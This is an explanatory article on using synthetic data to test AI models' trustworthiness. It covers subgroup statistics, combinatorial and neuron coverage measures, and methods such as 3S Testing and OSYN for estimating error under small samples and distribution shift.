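# Synthetic data for testing the trustworthiness of AI models

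## Why real test data leave gaps

Synthetic data are examples produced by rules, a simulator or a generative model, or made by editing real examples. People who test AI models use them when recorded data contain too few of the cases that matter, such as patients with a rare disease or cyclists on an icy road at night. The tester runs the model or product being tested on these examples and scores its outputs. Developers, auditors and regulators can then use the scores to judge the system's trustworthiness, meaning the properties that would justify relying on it.

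Developers usually test a machine-learning model on real data. They collect examples labeled with the right answers, train the model on most of them and keep the rest as a test set. The model could score well on the training examples just by memorizing them, but it never saw the test examples, so its score on those indicates how well it will do on new cases of the same kind.

Keeping test data separate from training data has become hard for models that train on much of the public internet, because a published test set can end up in what they train on. To prevent this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched AITE, a programme that keeps outside organisations' datasets in a closed environment and runs developers' models on them there. It began in July with three tests and results from a single model. A test set protected in this way still lacks any cases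 that nobody recorded.

### Which properties a test can reach

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. A companion guide, NIST's *Measure*, suggests ways to assess each one. Some can be assessed largely by giving the system inputs and scoring its outputs, but this method does little to assess others.

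| Characteristic | Meaning | What inputs and scored outputs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, accurately and under varied conditions | Most of it: error rates, overall and for separate parts of the data |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Behaviour under stress and in simulated danger, though not how well staff respond to an incident |
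| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or degrades gracefully | Resistance to the attacks that testers try, though not the controls on who has access |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Very little: the evidence lies in logs, records and assigned roles |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | Whether explanations are consistent and faithful; whether they help anyone takes a study with users |
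| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data | Whether outputs leak personal information, though not whether people consented |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination | Differences in error between groups, though not whether disabled people can use the system at all |

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics on its list. They also have the longest record of measurement. NIST has evaluated AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, and has typically measured accuracy and robustness. It is still investigating measures of bias, interpretability and transparency. The list may change, as NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment in December.

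Generated inputs can help only where inputs and outputs are the evidence. No quantity of synthetic patients will establish who answers for a misdiagnosis.

### What an average conceals

Most developers report only the average score on the held-out set. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues argued in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) that this average can hide poor performance in a subgroup, a part of the population that shares stated attributes, such as women over 75.

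A system can fail completely on a small subgroup without its overall score changing by more than the margin of error. For example, a system might score 90% on a test set of 10,000 cases. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary across new test sets of the same size, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of cases. Here it is 0.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.6 points either way. If 50 of the cases belong to one subgroup and the system gets them all wrong while still scoring 90% on the rest, the overall score is 89.55%, a drop of only 0.45 points.

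Scoring the 50 cases separately gives only an imprecise estimate of how well the system handles such cases. Suppose it gets 45 of them right, which is again 90%. The standard error is about 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 82% to 98%. (The formula behind this interval is rough for so few cases. Wilson's interval, a standard correction, runs from about 79% to 96%.) The result is compatible with a system that fails one such person in twenty and with a system that fails one in six. Comparisons between groups are even less precise. For two subgroups of 50, each scoring near 90%, a gap of up to about 12 points could be due to chance.

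Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. To know the subgroup's accuracy to within 2 percentage points, the tester needs about 860 cases from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 0.5% of the population and the tester samples at random, that means collecting and labelling over 170,000 cases.

Van Breugel and colleagues point out that a model's score on a subgroup is unbiased and converges on the true value as the test set grows, but its variance is high at the sizes people have. Their example is the Adult dataset, US census records often used to test income predictors. It includes so few older Black people that the measured accuracy for them is far from the true value. Models also tend to perform less consistently on small subgroups, which minorities are more likely to form, so the scores are least reliable for the people most at risk from a bad model.

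A perfect score needs a different calculation. If the system makes no mistakes on the 50 cases, the standard error formula gives zero, which would imply certainty. If p now stands for the true failure rate, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1−p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1−p) is close to −p for small p, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

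Under the rule of three, if a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 50 passes the rate could still be about 6%, and after 10,000 it could still be three in 10,000. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million takes three million independent trials without a failure. Frames from the same stretch of video are not independent, so fifty of them are closer to one trial than to fifty.

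All these margins also assume that the test cases come from the population of interest. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which introduced a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. When NIST analysed results from 22 language models on a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval for generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, so it does not account for kinds of question that the test lacks.

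The mix of cases in use can also come to differ from the mix in the test data. This is called a distribution shift, and the usual correction is to give more weight to cases that will become more common. Suppose the 50 people in the example are the over-75s, and a clinic where half the patients are over 75 wants to use the system. Each of the 50 must then count 100 times as much, and the reweighted test set of 10,000 gives about as much precision as 200 ordinary cases would. Researchers at Princeton University put 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

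### Why the cases are missing

A system's data space is the set of all inputs it could receive, described by attributes such as age, weather or type of request. A coverage gap is a region of that space with too few real test examples to support a conclusion, and coverage measures quantify how much is missing. The gaps have several causes, and a bigger budget helps with only some of them.

The most obvious cause of gaps is that some cases are rare. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in June 2025, gives the examples of extreme weather and rare illness, where ordinary records far outnumber the relevant ones. A test set can also miss rare cases entirely by chance. For example, a condition that affects one patient in 10,000 will be absent from about 37% of test sets of 10,000 patients. Labels can be scarce even where raw records are plentiful, because a label may require a specialist's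 time or years of follow-up to learn the patient's outcome. More spending can close gaps like these, at the sort of price calculated above.

Other cases are too dangerous to stage. A carmaker cannot send children into traffic to test whether a car brakes for them, and a bank would be unwise to give an untested AI agent access to customers' accounts to see whether a fraudster can persuade it to transfer money. Records of real accidents and frauds exist, but they cover only the conditions that happened to occur, and they often lack the measurements a tester would want.

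Testers also cannot get access to some data that already exist. Hospitals and banks hold many relevant cases but must keep them confidential. Removing the names may not be enough to allow sharing, because others can sometimes reconstruct anonymised records, as *AI Insights* notes. A closed test environment such as AITE eases this problem if the owner of the data agrees to take part.

Some data do not exist yet. A system may soon be used in a new country, or may have to handle a product or disease next year that has no records today. In *Beyond Privacy* (2023), van Breugel and van der Schaar name model testing as one of the main reasons to want data for settings where one has none. NIST also acknowledges that collecting data that reflect the full range of a system's operation is often difficult and sometimes impossible.

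The last gap is that real data lack pairs of cases that differ in only one attribute, and a larger test set would not fix this. Suppose a lender wants to know whether its model treats an applicant differently because she is a woman. The direct test is to compare her application with one that is identical except for sex, but no such application exists, so the tester has to create it. Real men and women in the lender's files also differ in income, occupation and credit history, so a difference in their approval rates mixes the effect of sex with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Statistical adjustment can remove only the effects of differences that someone measured.

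### Making cases, and what they are for

Testers make synthetic cases in several ways. The simplest is to use rules and templates that fill slots in a fixed pattern, such as the same loan request with different names and ages. A generative model learns the statistical patterns of a real dataset and produces new records that follow them, if needed only for a chosen subgroup. Testers can also alter part of a real case, for example by using software to add fog to a photograph. A simulator uses a model of the physics and people in a situation to compute how it unfolds, and can run the same near-collision a thousand times at different speeds. Language models write test material on request, from single questions to scenarios in which an AI agent has to act over many steps.

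Authors define synthetic data differently depending on the method they have in mind. Van Breugel and van der Schaar use the term only for the output of models fitted on real data. They exclude hand-designed equations and physics simulations, which they think are often too simple. A broader definition that includes these suits testing better, because a hand-built simulator can produce an event that appears in no dataset.

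Most synthetic data are used for training, where flaws matter less. A developer can tolerate many odd images in a generated training set because testing on held-out real images will show whether the added data helped. When the test images are themselves generated, the developer no longer has that check, and errors in the images lead to errors in the test results. For example, *AI Insights* warns that if developers set up synthetic test data along the same lines as the training data, a model can pass both stages and then fail on real data in production.

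How much a flaw in the generated cases matters depends on whether the tester is estimating or probing. Estimating means using test results to quantify how the system performs in a real population. Probing means using test cases to find out whether a failure can happen at all, but not how often it will. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme with a loosely similar division. The programme's model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, while red-teaming looks for what an adversary could make it do. A further stage, field testing, has people use the system in realistic settings.

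Suppose a driving system hits the pedestrian in 30 of 200 simulated night-time crossings. This is a strong result for probing, because if even one of those 30 crossings could really occur, and the simulator rendered it faithfully, the system has a fault worth investigating. The result is of little use for estimating the collision rate on real roads, because the 15% depends on the speeds, clothing and street lighting that the simulator's operator chose, and nobody has shown that real nights contain them in those proportions. Similarly, if three million simulated crossings produced no collisions, the rule of three would bound the collision rate for the simulator's mix of crossings, but not the rate on real roads.

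Developers can still estimate a model's score with generated data if they have evidence that the generated cases resemble real ones in whatever affects the score and occur in the right proportions. Using generated data for small subgroups relies on this kind of argument. Probing a model for failures requires only that each case be possible, show what it is supposed to show and carry the right label. Van Breugel and van der Schaar consider the quality of synthetic data hard to measure, but they think such data can indicate when a model *might* fail. A developer with a limited budget can then decide which expensive real cases to collect to find out whether it does.

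## Describing the data space and measuring what is missing

Before generating synthetic data, testers have to decide which cases they need. They describe the data space as a list of attributes and values, count the real test examples in each part of it, and set a minimum number for each part. They then list the parts that fall below the minimum as the cases to generate.

### Listing the conditions of use

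Makers of automated vehicles start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed the driving system to handle. A robotaxi's ODD might include lit city streets in dry weather and exclude snow. ISO (2023), the international standards body, published a hierarchy of attributes for describing an ODD. Shakeri (2024) of the German Aerospace Center lists its top-level attributes as scenery (such as junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

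Testers can then compare the ODD they want with the one the recordings cover. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, did this for urban trucks and trams. They broke manoeuvres such as reversing or turning at a narrow junction into their elements and considered which elements existing driving datasets include. Where roads were unlabelled, a recording's location and a public map could supply the details. Bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches are largely absent from the datasets, most of which were recorded from passenger cars. A low bridge is not an obstacle for a car, so the list of attributes has to suit the system being tested.

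Kroth and colleagues use the gaps to plan further recording. A crew can use a map to route a recording truck to cobbled streets and height restrictions, but not to temporary roadworks or a cyclist about to swerve. Crews can record these situations only by chance, so they are better candidates for synthetic generation.

### Counting combinations

A dataset can contain plenty of snow and plenty of cyclists but no cyclists in snow. Checking each value separately would miss this, while checking every full combination of values soon becomes impractical. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021, NIST draft) describes an intermediate measure called combinatorial coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of t attribute values that appear in at least one test. With n attributes of v values each, there are C(n,t) × vᵗ such combinations, where C(n,t)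 is the number of ways to choose t attributes from n.

Suppose a team describes the test images for a pedestrian detector by light, weather, road type, pedestrian type, distance and vehicle speed, with four values for each. Distance and speed are continuous, so the team divides each into four ranges.

| Attributes taken together | Ways to choose them | Value combinations for each choice | Total | Most that 24 images can contain |
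|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 20 | 64 | 1,280 | 480 |
| 6 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 24 |

Every image contains 15 pairs and 20 triples, so two dozen well-chosen images can include every pair but would still include under 40% of the triples.

If the team's real images contain 228 of the 240 pairs, pair coverage is 95%. The 12 missing pairs form a draft list of cases to generate, but some may be impossible. If one road type is a tunnel, the 12 might include two impossible pairs, tunnel with rain and tunnel with falling snow. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage over valid combinations only. Removing these two pairs raises coverage to 228 of 238, or 95.8%, and leaves ten pairs to generate. One image can cover several of these pairs if they don't require different values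 of the same attribute.

The argument for testing only pairs or triples comes from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues cite a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. Large test suites leave gaps even at this level. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests missed at least one combination of values for 18% of the pairs of variables.

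The argument is weaker for machine learning. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), at Virginia Tech and NIST, point out that many faults in ordinary software are deterministic, so a single test containing the combination that triggers them will expose them. A trained model's behaviour depends on how often a combination appeared in its training data, which simple coverage doesn't measure. They are concerned with training data, but relying on a single example is also a problem in testing. A detector may spot a child in fog in one image and miss the child in the next. After one success, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate for such images is 95%.

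One remedy is to require more than one example of everything. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, divide driving data into cells, each combining a type of scenario with a descriptive tag, and ask for n examples in each cell. Their score is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of cells),

where N is the number of examples in a cell and the sum runs over all cells. Taking the smaller of n and N prevents a surplus in one cell from hiding a shortage in another.

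They applied it to more than 200,000 scenarios from drone footage of German motorways, using ten scenario types and 18 tags, which makes 180 cells. Every cell held at least ten examples, so coverage(10) was 100%. By their counts, coverage(100) was about 97%, because nine cells held fewer than 100. The cell with the fewest had 12 examples, in which a vehicle changed lane ahead of another while a nearby vehicle moved to the right.

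### Searching for the broadest gaps

With dozens of attributes, the list of missing combinations becomes too long to read, and much of it is redundant. A dataset with too few widowed Hispanic people, for example, must also have too few widowed Hispanic women. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) therefore looks only for the most general gaps.

They define a pattern as a choice of values for some attributes that leaves the rest open. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than a threshold number of records match it. An uncovered pattern is *maximal* if reopening any one of its fixed attributes gives a pattern with enough records. For example, "widowed and Hispanic" is a maximal uncovered pattern if there are enough widowed people and enough Hispanic people but too few who are both. One of their algorithms starts with every attribute open and fixes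 them one at a time. It stops narrowing a pattern once that pattern is uncovered, because any narrower version is uncovered too. No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, since the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially. However, a search across 35 attributes of Airbnb listings took about ten seconds when it was limited to patterns that fix one or two attributes.

They also searched the COMPAS dataset, 6,889 records of people whom courts had scored for their risk of reoffending, using the attributes sex, age, race and marital status. Each attribute value on its own had at least ten records, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved just two attributes. Only two records described widowed Hispanic people, and both had reoffended several times. A model could learn from these two records that all widowed Hispanic people are dangerous.

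To find out whether gaps like these do harm, Asudeh and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. When the training data included no Hispanic women, the model was right about fewer than half of them, compared with 76% of people overall. Its accuracy for these women improved as the researchers added Hispanic women to the training data, and the gains slowed at around 40. With 20 test cases, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the shortfall is too large to explain by chance, but the slowdown could easily be noise.

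A person then has to decide which gaps matter. The researchers ruled out records with unknown marital status and people under 20 who were not single, and asked for enough data to fill every remaining gap involving two attributes. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most gaps still open. It returned five kinds of people to look for, including widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40. The researchers wanted more real records, but a tester could give the same list to a synthetic data generator.

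The researchers chose the threshold of ten, and they mention about 30 as a rule of thumb. Either threshold can be used to detect that a group is nearly absent, but measuring a system's accuracy for that group takes more cases, since even 50 leave a margin of error of several percentage points on each side.

### Choosing the mix and following the model's own rules

A test set can cover every pattern and still have the wrong proportions for a new setting. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITEST, a tool built at IBM Research that lets the user set these proportions. AITEST estimates the distribution of each column in a table and the links between pairs of columns, then generates records one column at a time so that each value fits the earlier ones. The user can override any of this. For example, if the training data have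 three men for every two women and the next market has equal numbers, the user enters the new ratio.

AITEST also defines its own measure of coverage, based on the model being tested. It trains a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the model's predictions. Each path through the tree is a set of conditions, such as income below $30,000 and age above 40. AITEST spreads the generated records evenly over the paths, so rare combinations of conditions get as many tests as common ones. This method works without access to the model's internals, but any rule that the tree fails to copy may go untested.

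Saha and colleagues compared records that AITEST generated without user settings or path coverage with ordinary held-out data on four datasets. They altered each record slightly and checked whether the model's prediction changed. It did for about 35% of the generated records and 34% of the real ones, so the generated data were about as good as the real data for finding unstable predictions.

AITEST's synthetic records were less reliable for estimating unfairness. The researchers used disparate impact, the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. US practice often treats a value below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. For a model trained on the Adult census data, disparate impact was 0.41 on the real test records but 0.85 on AITEST's records with equal numbers of men and women, so the model would have passed on the synthetic data. The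 generator probably lost some of the links between sex and the other columns, since changing the number of women shouldn't in itself change the ratio of rates within each group.

### Data without named attributes

Photographs and free text have no columns to count, so testers can measure density instead. They run each example through a neural network and use the output of one layer as the example's position in a space where similar inputs lie close together. Kernel density estimation then places a small, smooth hill at the position of every existing example and adds up the heights. The data are sparse where the total is low. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes *surprise adequacy*, which includes a measure of this kind. The measure scores a test input by how unlikely it is given the training set. The same calculation can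 identify generated images that fall where a real test set is sparse.

A low density doesn't show why an image is unusual. A corrupted file can have the same density as a photo of a rare animal, so someone has to look at the low-density images and identify what they have in common. The results also depend heavily on the network that supplies the positions. If it never learned to distinguish wheelchairs from bicycles, it will place them together and a shortage of wheelchairs will not show up. Generated images may also lie apart from real ones merely because their textures differ.

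Another approach looked for gaps inside the model being tested. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea came from code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because nearly all of the network's code runs on any input. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, one random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. DeepXplore altered images both to activate more neurons and to make similar models disagree. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving model steered into a guard rail when the researchers darkened the image.

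Critics suspected that the search for disagreement had found the errors and that coverage had contributed little. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued this from preliminary experiments. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) then tested the effect of generating test inputs to raise neuron coverage. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the model's predictions towards some answers.

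Later measures track groups of neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reviewed a leading one in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* and found that it breaks two basic requirements: adding tests should never lower the score, and the order of the tests should not affect it.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven neuron coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise did. The measures were better at tracking variety, registering how evenly a test set was spread over categories in 30 of 33 configurations. Neuron coverage may therefore help a tester notice a repetitive test set, but a high score is poor evidence that the tests would find faults. Measuring coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models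 rarely have.

### Test sets for language models

A language model accepts any text, so the attributes have to come from a taxonomy, a set of categories that someone defines. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) treats a taxonomy as the practical substitute for code coverage when each test is a task described in writing and the system's internals are hidden. Existing tests of AI agents each use their own improvised categories, so gaps in one can be hard to compare with those in another.

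Language models can now draft the taxonomy. Typically, a model reads a sample of requests or failures, proposes categories, merges overlapping ones and assigns every item to one. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) presents a taxonomy of language models' mistakes and automatically places 95.2% of 7,049 wrong answers in it. This is good coverage of mistakes that models have already made on existing questions, but it can't reveal mistakes that no existing question triggers.

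Another method compares a test set with newly generated cases. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) applies it to safety tests for agents that use software tools. For each case in the existing test set, a language model writes a safety rule that addresses the specific failure. An algorithm keeps a small set of rules that together deal with most of the cases. The researchers then apply these rules to the new cases. Any case that remains unsafe is of a kind the existing tests did not cover, and the fraction of such cases is the *uncovered rate*.

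This measures how incomplete the old tests are without a complete list of dangers, but the result depends on two other models. One generates the new cases, and if it misses the same dangers as the old tests, the uncovered rate will be low even though those dangers remain untested. The other classifies cases as safe or unsafe, and its errors directly affect the rate.

Models can also help grade taxonomies. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), two people and three language models rated 21 taxonomies of software-engineering data, some made by people and the rest generated with GPT-5.2. The models agreed with the people about as closely as the two people agreed with each other. Rejecting a muddled taxonomy therefore takes less human work, but both people and models will more easily judge the categories listed than notice a missing one.

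### Attributes that nobody listed

Every coverage score depends on which attributes and values the team has listed. Suppose a reviewer of the pedestrian detector notices that the list leaves out what people are carrying. The team adds this as a seventh attribute, with the values nothing, umbrella, pushchair and large box, and finds that everyone in its real images is carrying nothing. There are now C(7,2) × 16 = 336 possible pairs of values. The images contain the original 228 pairs and 24 new ones, because each of the 24 existing values appears with "nothing". Pair coverage drops from 95% to 75%, although neither the images nor the detector has changed.

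Real failures can depend on details that few people would list. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a trailer it had failed to recognise. The trailer was white against a bright sky and rode high off the ground. A list of weather, road types and vehicle types would not have included a trailer's colour relative to the sky.

Recorded data can reveal some gaps in a list of scenario types. De Gelder and colleagues calculated how much of their motorway footage fitted at least one of their ten types, and found that about 25% of the moments fitted none. In those moments, there were either no other vehicles or none doing anything on the list. Adding a type for driving with nobody ahead raised coverage to 100%. But the researchers warn that a list of just two types, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also cover 100%, so full coverage doesn't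 show that the types are detailed enough. The check also can't detect conditions that the cameras never recorded, or those that a vehicle will meet outside the domain its makers planned for.

Coverage also counts every gap equally. A child on an unlit road and an adult in light rain each count as one missing pair, although failing to detect the child is more likely to end in a death. A team that can generate only three of its ten missing pairs needs to know how often each occurs and how much harm a failure would do, which it has to learn from other sources, such as traffic counts and accident records.

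A team that can generate any image on request can quickly reach 100% pair coverage, and ten unconvincing pictures of fog will raise the score as much as ten convincing ones. It is safer to report coverage for the real data alone and again after adding generated cases, so that readers can see which parts of the data space only generated cases cover.

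## Generating cases for small groups and changed populations

When a table of records contains too few people from some group, a tester can train a generative model on the table and use it to produce more records for that group. Van Breugel and colleagues developed this idea into 3S Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing), a procedure meant for estimating how well a model performs rather than searching for its failures.

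### How 3S Testing works

The tester needs a labelled test set and a way to run the model, but not the model's internals or its training data. The usual estimate of a model's score on a subgroup is

A = (1/n) Σ M(f(x), y).

The sum runs over the n test cases in the subgroup, f(x) is the model's prediction for a case with features x, y is the correct label, and M scores the prediction. For accuracy, M is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. 3S applies the same formula to generated cases, in four steps.

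1. The tester trains a conditional generator on the whole real test set, including the labels. Van Breugel and colleagues mostly used CTGAN, which trains one neural network to produce records and another to tell them apart from real ones. "Conditional" means that the user can fix some values, such as female and over 75, and the generator fills in the rest.
2. The tester fixes the values that define the subgroup and generates plenty of records. In the experiments, every subgroup got as many as the largest one had in the real test set.
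3. The tester runs the model on these records and calculates A.
4. The tester trains more generators from different random starting points and repeats steps 2 and 3 with each. The average of the K scores is the estimate, and the interval extends two standard deviations of those scores either way.

The generator can help because it learns from everyone in the test set. If blood pressure predicts strokes in much the same way in women over 75 as in other patients, the generator can learn the relationship from thousands of records and needs the few records from older women only to learn how they differ. But the generator also produces the labels, so if it gets the relationship wrong, some of the model's correct predictions will count as errors.

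The use of several generators comes from *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), which showed that treating synthetic data as real gives poor estimates of both a model's performance and the uncertainty about it. Differences between the generators' results for a subgroup reveal some of that uncertainty. However, the generators all learn from the same test set, so these differences mainly reflect randomness in training. They may not reflect how the results would change if the test set had included different older women, and they can't reveal a mistake that all the generators make.

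Over 20 random splits of the data, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower and contained the true score more often than intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the real test set and recalculates the score. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of generators, and the other experiments used only one.

### Accuracy on small subgroups

Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets, including the Adult census records and records of Covid-19 patients in Brazil. They set aside a much larger real sample as a reference to measure each estimate's error. In the split they report, they used 8,400 records to train the predictive model, 2,100 as the test set and 19,600 as the reference. They repeated the experiment ten times with different test sets. For small subgroups, 3S generally came closer to the reference score than the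 real test data alone did, and its estimates varied less between test sets.

They also looked at groups defined by two attributes, such as young women. For these groups, the 3S estimates differed from the reference scores by 11.90 percentage points on average, compared with 20.29 for estimates from the real test data. Both errors are surprisingly large. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 100 real test cases, and with 100 cases the standard error of an accuracy score can't exceed 5 points. If these scores are accuracies, chance can't explain most of the 20-point error, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing sampling error.

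The choice of generator also made a large difference. CTGAN's estimates were within 3 points of the reference for four of the five racial groups in the Adult data, but 17.6 points off for the group that made up 9% of the data. A test set of 2,100 would contain about 190 real people from that group, enough for a typical error of under 3 points. Two other kinds of generator were off by 16 to 38 points. One of these differed from CTGAN by only 0.06 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real data, so a tester can't assume a small distance means a small error.

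The researchers say 3S isn't worth using when a subgroup has plenty of real cases, because it adds work without improving accuracy. They also advise collecting more data instead of using 3S when there are fewer than ten real cases, since its intervals were then 10 to 20 points wide. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, as tuning the generator took under five minutes for four of the datasets and 38 minutes for the largest.

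### Predicting results in another population

The same generator can simulate a distribution shift. The tester chooses some features, c, and gives them a new distribution. The generator then fills in everything else as it would have done before:

pˢ(x) = pˢ(x_c) × p(x_rest | x_c).

Here pˢ(x_c) is the new distribution of the chosen features, and p(x_rest | x_c) is the distribution of all the others, including the label, given the chosen ones. For example, a clinic might know only that its patients' ages average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The tester draws ages from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation and has the generator produce a blood pressure, a medical history and an outcome to go with each. The formula assumes that a 70-year-old at the new clinic is like a 70-year-old in the original data. If the new clinic's patients are sicker at every age, the estimate will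 be wrong however many records the tester generates.

A tester who knows nothing about the new population can shift one feature at a time, such as by raising the average age in steps, and plot the model's accuracy at each step. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that these curves can show useful trends even where the absolute numbers are inaccurate.

Their main test of a known shift used records of prostate cancer patients. They trained seven kinds of model to predict death in US patients, trained the generator on US data too, and then tried to predict how accurate each model would be on UK patients. They took only the distribution of one to four features from the UK data.

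| Method | What it uses from the UK | Average error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted US test score | Nothing | 0.258 |
| Resampling US patients to match the UK mix | A few features | 0.180 |
| Three methods designed for shifted data | All features, but no outcomes | 0.201 to 0.249 |
| 3S | A few features | 0.023 |

An error of 0.258 means the US score was off by about 26 percentage points. 3S was off by about 2 and ranked the models correctly. Its estimates were worse when the researchers used only one UK feature, because the assumption behind the formula then failed. In a similar experiment with Covid-19 patients, the researchers used data from the south of Brazil to predict results in the north. The average error fell from 0.226 to 0.045, although the error for one model, a neural network, was still 0.178.

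For the cancer result, the researchers selected patients in both countries so that exactly half had died, whereas 94% of patients in the full US data survived. A hospital would therefore not see the predicted accuracies among its ordinary patients. Fixing the death rate at 50% in both samples also removed one way the two populations could have differed.

### A lower bound on the error rate

3S gives an estimate with no guarantee. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*. Their method, OSYN, calculates a lower bound on a model's true error rate, for example that the model is wrong on at least 9% of cases. They set the confidence level at about 80% or higher, so up to about one bound in five could be wrong.

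OSYN divides the data space into regions, usually one around each real test case, and compares the model's results on synthetic and real cases in the same region. The bound is

true error ≥ (√(F − ε − B + D) − √D)².

F is the model's error rate on the synthetic cases. The term ε measures how much the model's errors on synthetic cases differ from its errors on the real cases nearby. B allows for the small number of real cases, and D for the limited number of synthetic ones. Generating more synthetic cases shrinks D towards zero but doesn't reduce B, so the bound approaches F − ε − B. B is about 4 percentage points with 500 equally weighted regions and a 20% chance of failure allowed for this part of the calculation.

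Since a higher bound is more informative, OSYN searches for synthetic cases that raise it. In each of 15 rounds it generates 50,000 cases, assigns them to regions and keeps those with the highest value of

ℓ(u) − |ℓ(u) − ℓ(s)|,

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, u is a synthetic case and s is the real case in its region. If the model gets the real case right, every synthetic case in the region scores 0, since any error it adds to F it also adds to ε. If the model gets the real case wrong, a synthetic case that the model also gets wrong scores 1, and one that it gets right scores −1.

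So F − ε can't exceed the share of synthetic cases that lie in regions where the model failed on the real case. A new kind of failure that appears only in synthetic cases can't raise the bound, because all the evidence of errors comes from the real test cases. The generator only determines how much weight each real case gets.

That contribution is valuable when the real test set has the wrong mix of cases. In the main experiments, Hoang Thanh and colleagues deliberately used 500 real cases, of which 200 belonged to the rarer class, far more than its natural share. On a bank marketing dataset, one model's true error rate was 10.2%. OSYN's bound was 9.6%, while a bound from bootstrapping the 500 cases was 25.3%. Averaging the model's errors over unselected synthetic cases gave 21.5%. Across eight models and three datasets, every OSYN bound was below the true error, by at most 4.5 percentage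 points. The researchers didn't compare OSYN with the simplest remedy, reweighting the 500 cases to match the known class proportions.

The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The real cases must be a random sample from the population, which these 500 were not. The number of synthetic cases in each region must also follow the true probability of that region. Nobody knows those probabilities, so OSYN takes them from the generator and then adjusts the counts towards equality to make B smaller. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the generator on the large reference set that also supplied the true error rates, but a tester with that much labelled data wouldn't need OSYN.

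They also tried generators trained on the 500 cases alone. For a neural network with a true error rate of 10.5%, the unselected synthetic cases gave an error rate of 46.5%, but OSYN's bound was still 8.3%. OSYN's result is to be expected if the real cases supply the errors. The 46.5% estimate is a reason for caution about 3S, which relies on the direct estimate. The generator was the same kind that van Breugel and colleagues used, and 500 cases were too few to train it well.

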